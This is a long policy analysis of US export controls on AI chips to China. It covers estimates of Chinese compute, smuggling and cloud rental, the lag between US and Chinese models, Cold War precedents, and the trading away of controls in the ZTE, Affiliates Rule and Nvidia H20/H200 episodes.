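The gap in current production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations reached similar figures on assumptions that favoured Huawei. It estimated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's. Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would supply only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026.

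These estimates are the defenders' best evidence because the shortfall can be linked to particular controls. According to CFR, American and allied restrictions on equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at the 7-nanometre node. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle to higher output. The memory controls may have taken full effect only gradually. Chinese firms had stockpiled enough memory to meet their needs for the next few years, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

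SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, was more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 wafers, and conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But a die is only the bare processor, and a finished accelerator also needs memory, so Huawei's output could be as low as Epoch AI estimates even if SMIC has spare capacity. With that capacity, Chinese production could rise quickly if China could get enough memory.

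Huawei said in February 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, although American restrictions on Nvidia made that easier. It has also brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, by three quarters to early 2027.

### Smuggled and rented chips

China has more computing power than its factories can supply because companies also import, smuggle and rent it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on indictments and news investigations and found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated with 90 per cent confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through purchases by universities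 and shipments via Southeast Asia.

Another large leak came from TSMC. RAND estimates that illicit production there gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s, though the chips were about four years behind the best. Critics say leaks on this scale show that the controls are porous. The smuggling also suggests that the controls restrict supply, since buyers would have little reason to use middlemen if they could legally get as many chips as they wanted.

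IFP forecast in October 2026 that the computing power available to China would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million of the 2027 total, nearly a third, from data centres abroad, up from 1 million in 2026. If the United States stopped all of this renting, China would still have 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027 under the forecast, up from 3.6 million excluding rented chips in 2026.

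Rental is the least certain part of any such forecast, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that the main American providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, so renting even 5 per cent of their stock to Chinese firms would amount to 800,000.

IFP made its forecast before BIS restricted overseas rental in November. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a firm that researches China's economy, estimated how enforcement might change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese firms. In its looser scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, it stops smuggling, restricts remote access and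 withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

| Scenario | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | Grows strongly | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Looser controls | Grows weakly | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | Grows strongly | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | Grows weakly | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Compared with looser controls, strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage by 2030 if Chinese chip production is weak, but raises it by only two-thirds if production is strong. The scenarios treat production as independent of enforcement. Critics would dispute this because they expect tighter controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking. If they are right, the fair comparison may be between looser controls with weak production and strict enforcement with strong production, which both give the United States a five-to-one advantage.

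### The gap between models

The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that combines several tests, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368.

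The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The lag is also an imperfect measure of the effect of chip controls, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind although Amazon faces no such controls.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and in October it estimated that they lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, wrote that American laboratories led Chinese ones by six to nine months.

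The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may be the better guide. As Raschka notes, American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released. If so, the true gap is larger than comparisons of public models suggest.

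### Why a large compute gap can produce a small model gap

Amodei's 2025 guess about how fast training costs fall implies that a developer with equally good methods and a seventh of the leader's computing power should be about 17 months behind. IFP put the actual gap at 6.5 months, which at the same rate of progress is the expected lag for a developer with about half the leader's computing power.

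Part of the explanation is that no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips. Competing American laboratories divide the country's supply, and they also use their chips for experiments and for running finished models. A single training run can be fairly small. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

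An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer achieved 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. This is less than 1 per cent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP credits to China, so a Chinese company could assemble enough chips for such a run even under the controls.

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Developers can learn some of these improvements from published papers and open models. But Kaplan considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas, and it may keep the best ones secret for a while.

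Chinese developers may also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP considers this a key reason that Chinese models stay close to American ones. American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling models without permission, which China's government denies. According to the Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot has credited the performance of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own architecture. She Zongming adds that Moonshot improved the model again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress independently, though it could have collected data before the defences improved.

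DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appeared. The company used Nvidia's H800, and RAND attributes its rise to the errors in the 2022 rule that left this chip unrestricted. Its success shows how much a Chinese company could do with the chips it was still allowed to buy, but little about what it could have done without them.

A chip shortage probably matters more after training, when it limits how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack expects this limit to become more important as AI improves. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This is consistent with such a limit, but lower prices and free downloads also reduce the Chinese firms' revenue.

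Open weights weaken this limit outside China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American computing infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. A foreign company can download Kimi and run it on Nvidia chips without using any of China's chips. This helps Chinese developers win users abroad, but a Chinese government agency would take a considerable risk by running sensitive work in a foreign data centre.

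### Military capability

There is little direct evidence that the controls have affected China's military capability. China's armed forces do not publish test scores for the AI they use, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weapons programme is late because it lacked chips. Chan testified that the military and security agencies have long sought AI for offensive and defensive purposes. The testimony and the warnings BIS gave in 2022 about missiles and nuclear weapons establish this interest, but neither is evidence that the controls have slowed a particular programme.

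The commercial gaps are weak evidence of how far denial has held back China's military, because a government can give its army first claim on scarce chips and civilian companies may bear most of the shortage. If the armed forces took 1 per cent of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that China did not rent abroad in 2026, they would have 36,000, more than the roughly 25,000 older processors that CSIS says were used to train GPT-4 in 2023. They could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapt it instead of training a model from scratch.

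The controls also leave China free to make the older chips that many weapons use. The controls are more likely to affect military work that needs a great deal of computing power, such as running millions of AI agents at once or simulating many possible battles. If AI comes to matter to armies mainly for such work, a sevenfold or ninefold American advantage in chips could be important even if the two countries' models were equally good. There is no public record of a conflict or exercise that would test this.

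### The Cold War embargo

More is known about the Soviet Union, partly because a KGB defector supplied documents on how Moscow obtained Western technology. The US Defense Department used them to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. CoCom, the Western export control group, operated throughout that decade.

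By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology around the world, some 60 of them based at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. American and West German companies willingly helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory, and Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold machinery that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom governments also granted one another thousands of exceptions to the export controls each year during détente in the 1970s.

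A shrinking lead does not prove that the embargo failed, because the lead might have shrunk faster without it. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control programme, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. His figure covers a broader field than the later estimate for microelectronics, but the difference shows how rough such estimates are. Both came from the Defense Department, which wanted strict controls.

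*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Soviet inefficiency may have mattered more than the embargo. Soviet factories struggled to use the technology they acquired and to spread it to other factories. The managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers change the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Soviet engineers also tried to catch up by copying Western equipment, but by the time they had reproduced a production plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. Military research and civilian industry contributed little to each other.

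China lacks many of the Soviet Union's weaknesses. Its companies compete for customers, learn from foreign technology and develop it further. Huawei recovered from American sanctions that commentators had expected to cripple it, and built its own phone operating system. If Soviet inefficiency caused much of the technological lag that people attribute to CoCom, a similar embargo should hold China back less.

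The Soviet comparison is less discouraging for the controls on chipmaking equipment. The Soviet Union could buy a milling machine from one willing seller and put it to use, but an advanced chip factory needs many kinds of machine, including ASML's, and engineers to keep them supplied and repaired. SMIC's long stay at 7 nanometres suggests that these machines are hard to replace, even for a capable industry, although American and allied companies have also kept advancing the frontier in the meantime.

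## Controls imposed in order to be lifted, 2018 to 2025

The chip rule of October 2022 set no conditions that China could meet to have it removed. In three other disputes between 2018 and 2025, the United States lifted or suspended an export control as part of a deal, each time within three months of imposing it. These disputes were over the telecommunications firm ZTE, chip-design software, and the subsidiaries of firms on the Entity List. By the time of the last two, the Chinese government was using export controls of its own.

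### ZTE, 2018

ZTE relied on American suppliers to make its phones and build its networks. In March 2017 it admitted breaking US law through its trade with Iran and North Korea. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) announced combined penalties of $1.19 billion from three departments. Commerce suspended $300 million of its share for a seven-year probation, "to deter future violations". It also held in reserve an order that would bar American firms from supplying ZTE. This is officially called a "denial order", but it punishes a company for breaking the law and is unrelated to strategic denial.

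The reserve ban failed as a deterrent within thirteen months. BIS activated it on 15 April 2018 after learning that ZTE had paid bonuses to numerous employees responsible for the violations instead of disciplining them, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). ZTE could no longer buy the American parts it needed. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, wrote that ZTE reportedly had to cease operations.

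On 13 May President Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping were "working together" to get ZTE back into business (Benton's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE*). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced a settlement on 7 June. ZTE had to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its whole board and senior leadership, and pay for a team of compliance officers answerable to BIS. For ten years, BIS could activate a new ban after any further violation (Benton's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement*).

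BIS tied relief to a payment that anyone could check. It told companies that it would lift the ban once ZTE had paid, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. In the meantime, it let suppliers support ZTE's existing phones and networks. ZTE replaced its directors and paid, and Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, shortly after the last $400 million reached escrow (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). In August the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) named the head of the monitoring team and gave the total fine as $1.761 billion, which appears to combine the new $1.4 billion with the unsuspended $361 million of Commerce's 2017 penalty.

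The settlement resembles the Unverified List policy of 2022 as a form of coercion. ZTE knew exactly what it had to do and would have had to close if it refused, and BIS had little reason to keep the ban once ZTE had paid and replaced its management. Ross also renewed the threat, saying "We still retain the power to shut them down again" in an interview quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

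BIS imposed the ban because of ZTE's violation, but that does not explain why a president took up one company's case or why the ban ended so soon. Washington and Beijing were in a trade dispute at the time, and *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) described lifting the ban as a key Chinese demand. *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal* (Gillison, 2018) reported that Beijing had offered to buy more American goods a few days before the settlement. Ross, who had met Vice Premier Liu He in Beijing on 3 June, denied any connection.

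The published terms support Ross, because they all concerned ZTE's money, managers or conduct. But the timing suggests that diplomacy at least hastened the deal. FreightWaves' *Commerce lifts ZTE export ban* even described the Chinese government as the other party to the deal. If Washington hoped to use the ban in the trade talks, it gained little, because the talks had stalled by the time ZTE resumed operations.

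Mixing the two purposes also makes later punishments harder to interpret. A government that has seen a president bargain over a legal penalty may treat the next one as negotiable, and a company may break the rules hoping its own government will negotiate a way out. The size of the fine somewhat discourages such violations, but ZTE had already paid one record fine and then broken the settlement.

### Chip-design software, May to July 2025

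By 2025, China could retaliate with export controls of its own. When Trump announced steep tariffs on 2 April, China responded by requiring export licences for several rare earths, which slowed shipments at once. In Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to reduce their tariffs, and China agreed to ease the rare-earth controls.

As the trade negotiators were finishing their talks, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* reports that the Chinese government was furious and considered the warning a breach of the days-old truce. It is unclear whether the American negotiators knew the warning was coming. According to CSIS, China then stopped all rare earth exports to every country.

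BIS responded with letters to individual suppliers. It required licences to export chip-design software and ethane, a gas used to make plastics, to China. It also suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

BIS restricted chip design software and ethane at the same time, shortly before another round of talks. Chinese companies need the software to design AI accelerators, so restricting it alone could have looked like strategic denial, but ethane has no clear military importance. CSIS concluded that the measures on both sides were "merely bargaining chips", and Just Security also judged that US trade negotiators wanted leverage.

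The two governments reached a deal in London in June. China committed to licensing rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift the new curbs, which had been in place for only a few weeks. CSIS also counts allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 among the American concessions, although Chinese officials said Washington had made that decision on its own.

The promise to lift the curbs was easier to believe than most such promises, because restricting ethane cost the United States sales and served no purpose beyond leverage. In the earlier inequality, *a* was high. This helps explain how the two sides could reach a deal so soon after the Geneva agreement broke down.

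According to CSIS, Washington also implicitly committed to holding back new export controls on China. This promise was much weaker because neither side had published it, so they could disagree about what it covered, and because it restrained an agency whose ordinary work is to write such controls.

### The affiliates rule, September to November 2025

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which covered firms at least half owned by listed companies. BIS added the stakes of several owners together, so a firm owned one quarter each by two listed companies would also need licences. It took the 50 per cent standard from long-standing Treasury practice, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025).

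In *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that loopholes had undermined American security and that the agency was closing them. He made no demand of China and set no end date, and nothing in the announcement suggests that BIS wrote the rule to trade it away. By the tests applied to the 2022 rules, the rule counts as strategic denial, or at least as closing a gap in it. Beijing, however, could see it as a breach of the implicit promise made in June.

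China replied on 9 October with a much broader version of its rare-earth controls. In MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the Chinese commerce ministry borrowed several American methods:

- Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, chipmaking materials and components if listed rare earths from China made up 0.1 per cent or more of the value. One dollar's worth in a $1,000 component would be enough.
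- They would also need one if they had made the goods from Chinese rare earths with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as under the US foreign direct product rule.
- China would in principle refuse exports to foreign militaries, to organisations on its own control lists, and to subsidiaries in which those organisations held 50 per cent or more.
- It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military uses.

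Case-by-case review of advanced chips gave Beijing considerable bargaining power. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have had to ask Chinese officials for materials, and the officials could have made them wait without announcing a cut-off. The ministry presented the controls as a matter of national security, as BIS had presented its rule. It also said their scope was limited and it would make licensing easier (SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, 2025).

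Some of the Chinese controls took effect at once and others on 8 November, while those covering foreign-made goods were due to begin on 1 December (Mayer Brown 2025). That left 53 days for a deal before the most disruptive part began. Trump also set a deadline, saying on 10 October that he would put a 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed the truce. White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the American account of the terms:

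- China would suspend the October controls. It would also issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.
- The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November.
- China would suspend the tariffs and other countermeasures it had adopted against the United States since March, and end its investigations of American semiconductor companies.
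- The United States would take 10 percentage points off its tariffs on Chinese goods, leave other increases suspended, and suspend its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding.
- China would restrict exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. It would buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.

The Treasury Secretary, rather than BIS, announced the suspension of the BIS rule in a television interview on 30 October, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted with some surprise. This fits the view that trade negotiators decided what would happen to the rule, and not the officials who had written it for security reasons.

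In the Federal Register (2025), BIS arranged for the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless it acted again. This gave immediate relief but kept the threat in place by default. When the date came, the two governments renewed their suspensions for only two months, until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China later extended a separate suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

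A suspended rule can still affect companies. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) advised clients to spend the year finding out who owned their customers. An exporter that takes this advice may drop a customer with a listed owner even though selling to it is legal again. Some of the harm to China may therefore have continued under the truce.

### Who coerced whom

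| | ZTE, 2018 | Design software, 2025 | Affiliates Rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 April to 13 July | May to July | 29 September to 9 November |
| American demand | Pay a fine, replace the leadership, accept monitors | Resume rare-earth exports | None at first; later, drop the October rare-earth controls |
| Harm to the target | Near-closure of the company | A few weeks without new supplies of software, ethane and some equipment | Six weeks of restrictions on subsidiaries, with some exceptions |
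| American promise | Lift the ban on payment | Lift the curbs if China licensed exports | Suspend the rule for a year |
| What the target did | Paid $1.4 billion and replaced its board | Agreed to license rare-earth exports | Imposed its own controls, then suspended them |
| What the United States gave up | The ban, with another in reserve for ten years | All the new curbs | The rule, with automatic return after a year |

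A defender of American policy can read the table as a record of successful coercion, in which Washington imposed controls it could easily reverse and lifted or suspended them when the other side gave it something. The ZTE case supports this reading best. The software curbs, taken by themselves, also support it, since they had a recognisable purpose and China made a matching concession within weeks.

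The Affiliates Rule is hard to classify as coercion from the start, because it is unclear what the United States was trying to get. BIS asked for nothing when it issued the rule, and the main concession Washington obtained for suspending it was that China suspended the controls it had imposed in response. BIS had said the rule closed a significant loophole in its lists, but reopened the loophole by suspending the rule six weeks after issuing it.

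On the opposite reading, China coerced the United States in 2025, and the United States gave up measures of its own to recover supplies it had before. The order of events favours this view. China cut off rare earths in May and threatened a far wider cut-off in October, and each time the United States gave up export controls a few weeks later. The White House's own list of terms also supports it, since seven of the ten Chinese actions listed reversed or paused tariffs, restrictions, investigations or interruptions of trade.

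The Chinese threat also seems to have been the larger of the two in October. BIS estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year would spare exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure understates the rule's harm because it omits sales that companies would have dropped, but China was threatening manufacturers worldwide. Neither side had felt the full effect of the other's controls when they made the deal, because some exceptions to the American rule were still in force and China had not yet started applying its controls to foreign-made goods.

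To get its way, however, China gave up, at least temporarily, the most far-reaching export controls it had ever announced, and it made promises about soybeans and fentanyl that went beyond restoring earlier trade. Because China published no demand in October, nobody outside the two governments can be sure that the suspension of the Affiliates Rule was what it wanted most.

### Better off than before?

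Whether a deal counts as a gain depends on the starting point. Suppose a country receives 100 units of a mineral each month before a dispute, 20 at the worst moment and 80 after a deal. Its negotiators can truthfully report a gain of 60, although the country gets 20 units a month less than before the dispute. If it also gave up an export control to get the deal, its loss is larger.

The United States was in a better position after the ZTE case than in March 2018. It had gained another $1.4 billion in payments and escrow, new management at the company, its own monitors there, and a probation of ten years instead of seven. It gained nothing comparable from China's government.

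The software deal looks like a gain for Washington only when compared with late May 2025, after China had stopped its rare earth exports. At the start of April, American companies could buy those rare earths without the new licences, and Chinese companies could buy American design software. After the deal, Chinese companies could buy the software again, but American companies needed licences that Beijing could delay or refuse. Washington kept some of its new tariffs, so export controls were only part of the outcome. It might also have done worse without the software curbs, if China had then had no reason to resume exports.

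The autumn deal left the United States without a rule that BIS had considered necessary, but with Chinese promises that could in principle have more than made up for the loss. The White House said the general licences would amount to removing controls China had imposed since 2023. A year later, rare-earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated, and Washington was still asking Beijing to ease its curbs, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases.

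At talks in Geneva, London and South Korea, China had by then promised easier access to its minerals. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne that the Chinese had learned to fulfil their promises "step by step". This is a sensible precaution for a government that doubts American assurances, and it also preserves leverage. Washington gave Beijing some grounds for doubt when it issued the Affiliates Rule three months after the London deal, and again in November 2026, when BIS (2026) restricted remote access to advanced chips while the truce was still in force.

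### What remained after the curbs ended

When the United States cut off design software, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies to speed up the development of domestic alternatives. CSIS reports that the urgency did not fade when BIS lifted the curbs a few weeks later. China already wanted to replace American technology, so the curbs cannot account for all of this effort, but they showed Chinese officials that Washington would use access to the software as a weapon in a trade dispute.

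Washington therefore strengthened China's push for substitutes, one of the main drawbacks of strategic denial, without keeping the software from China for long. If the Chinese programs improve enough, a second cut-off will do less harm and win a smaller concession, and American suppliers will lose customers as well as leverage.

The exchange also made it harder to recruit allies. Just Security and CSIS both warn that governments will hesitate to adopt costly controls if they think the United States may trade its own away. A Dutch or Japanese official who restricted a national company's sales for security reasons would have some trouble defending that decision after Washington exchanged similar restrictions for minerals.

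China's leverage can weaken in the same way. The United States signed critical minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand during the Asian trip on which Trump agreed to the truce. New mines and refineries take years to build, but each interruption in supply gives buyers another reason to fund them.

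## Whether a control meant to last can be bargained away

Washington gave up its 2025 curbs on ethane and chip-design software within weeks and lost little. The limits on AI chips are harder to trade away, because BIS wrote them to keep China short of computing power and lifting them eases the shortage. The Trump administration has nevertheless relaxed them for two Nvidia chips, the H20 in 2025 and the more powerful H200 in 2026.

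### One control, two aims

The case against using one control for both coercion and strategic denial has three steps:

1. A target makes concessions under coercion only if it expects relief in return.
2. A control imposed for strategic denial is useful only while it stays in force.
3. No concession short of giving up the capability removes the reason for the control.

A government that has won its concession will therefore still want to keep the control. The target can foresee this, so it does not believe the promise of relief and concedes nothing.

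Suppose the exporting state gains *v* by keeping the control after the target has complied, and *g* by lifting it as promised, where *g* includes export sales and a reputation for honouring deals. Its promise to lift the control is believable only if *g* is larger than *v*. Suppose *g* is 20. Withholding ethane was worth almost nothing to the United States, so *v* was near zero and China could expect relief. If withholding the newest AI chips is worth 100, China should expect none, and *a* in the earlier inequality is close to zero. A larger one-off concession would not help China, because Washington would already have it when deciding whether to lift the control.

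If the target can withdraw its concession, however, the calculation changes. If Beijing licenses rare earths month by month, *g* includes the value of next month's supply, which could be large. The two sides can also trade in instalments. Once a Chinese company has 10,000 new accelerators in its data centre, it has that much relief without relying on a promise.

Bargaining with a denial control may therefore still be possible, but coercion fails if the target doubts the promise of chips, and delivering them weakens denial by giving the rival more computing power.

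Bargaining also affects governments and companies outside the deal. The 2025 exchanges gave allies a reason to hesitate before adopting costly controls of their own. CSIS adds that such exchanges raise doubts about the purpose of any shared control and make new American proposals look temporary and economically motivated.

### Carter, Reagan and the "light switch"

CSIS also writes that the United States never treated export controls as bargaining chips in the past, and that officials changed them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. The Cold War record is less consistent than that, and easing controls when an adversary behaves better is already close to coercion.

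The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports for foreign policy goals as well as security. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says Presidents Carter and Reagan used this power in response to the Soviet trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Officials on Carter's National Security Council called for "conditioned flexibility", in which Washington would tighten or relax controls to influence Soviet conduct. At other times, State Department officials wanted to ease technology controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms control measures.

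Much of this bargaining concerned goods outside the allied embargo. Carter's officials wanted to restrict oil and gas exploration equipment and common computer products that CoCom, the Western export control group, allowed its members to sell. Washington could therefore relax these controls without supplying anything the allies had agreed to withhold. In terms of the argument above, the United States was using goods with a low *v* for coercion and goods with a high *v* for denial.

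Even this arrangement caused resentment. American and foreign companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy, because they could not sign contracts or plan sales when Washington might grant or withdraw permission. Allied governments refused to let CoCom become "a political instrument" and objected when the United States presented foreign policy aims as matters of national security.

These complaints show that linkage caused friction, but not that it ruined the embargo, since CoCom lasted until 1994. There is also little sign that linkage won many concessions from Moscow, as Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

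### The H20, April to August 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred sales of the H20 to China without a licence. By August it had reversed itself, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

American officials said openly that the reversal was part of a bargain with China. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in its trade deal along with rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip that Washington had used in the Geneva and London talks. These statements support CSIS's view that the H20 was one of the American concessions in the June deal, but Chinese officials said Washington had acted on its own.

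Each side had a reason to prefer its own account. American officials needed to justify selling chips that their department had restricted three months earlier. If China had admitted making concessions to get the H20, it would have confirmed how much its companies needed American hardware. The American account fits the timing better, but that does not prove Washington imposed the restriction to trade it away. The administration made no public demand in April and may have realized the control was useful as leverage only when China cut off rare earths. It later traded away the Affiliates Rule in much the same way.

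If releasing the H20 helped restart rare-earth exports, a chip control served as leverage at least once. But the United States gave up less by releasing the H20 than it would have by releasing a frontier chip, because Nvidia had deliberately made the H20 weaker than the chips it sold elsewhere.

The 15 per cent share came from American companies, two months after the London deal. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, who objected at the time: "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." He complained that the government was gambling with national security to raise revenue.

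### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

The H200 was a bigger concession. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell, and companies use it both to train and to run advanced AI models. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026.

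The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 that triggered the control in 2022. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from them;
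- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped for use in the United States;
- the sale does not break the rules on military users and uses;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

Under the volume cap, if American customers had received one million H200s, Nvidia could ship up to 500,000 to China. BIS said it wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing did not exceed American capability or supply. That is still a denial aim, but a much more modest one than the "as large of a lead as possible" that Jake Sullivan called for in 2022. The rule also moves back towards the sliding scale he had rejected, because the United States now allows Nvidia to sell China a chip it used to withhold, now that American companies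 have moved on to a better one.

The government collects its share through a tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff applies to certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not meant for use there. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore goes to the United States for testing, incurs the tariff and continues to China. The chips may take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

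Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia during these negotiations, testified to members of Congress on 1 December 2026 about how the two sides set the percentage. According to Cameron, he said that Trump first asked for 50 per cent, that he himself suggested 15, and that he accepted when Trump decided on 25. He called the chance to compete in China "a big gift". Trump has also described the arrangement as a transaction, saying that his government allows the sales and receives a quarter of what the chips are worth (Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*).

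None of the rule's conditions concerns the conduct of the Chinese government. BIS could consider an application without any concession from China, such as an agreement to license mineral exports. By the tests that identified the two aims of the October 2022 rules, this was not coercion of China. An American company faced a restriction, negotiated and paid for relief.

### From approval to delivery

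Permission to sell led to few sales at first. Chinese technology companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Nearly 580,000 of those approved were H200s.

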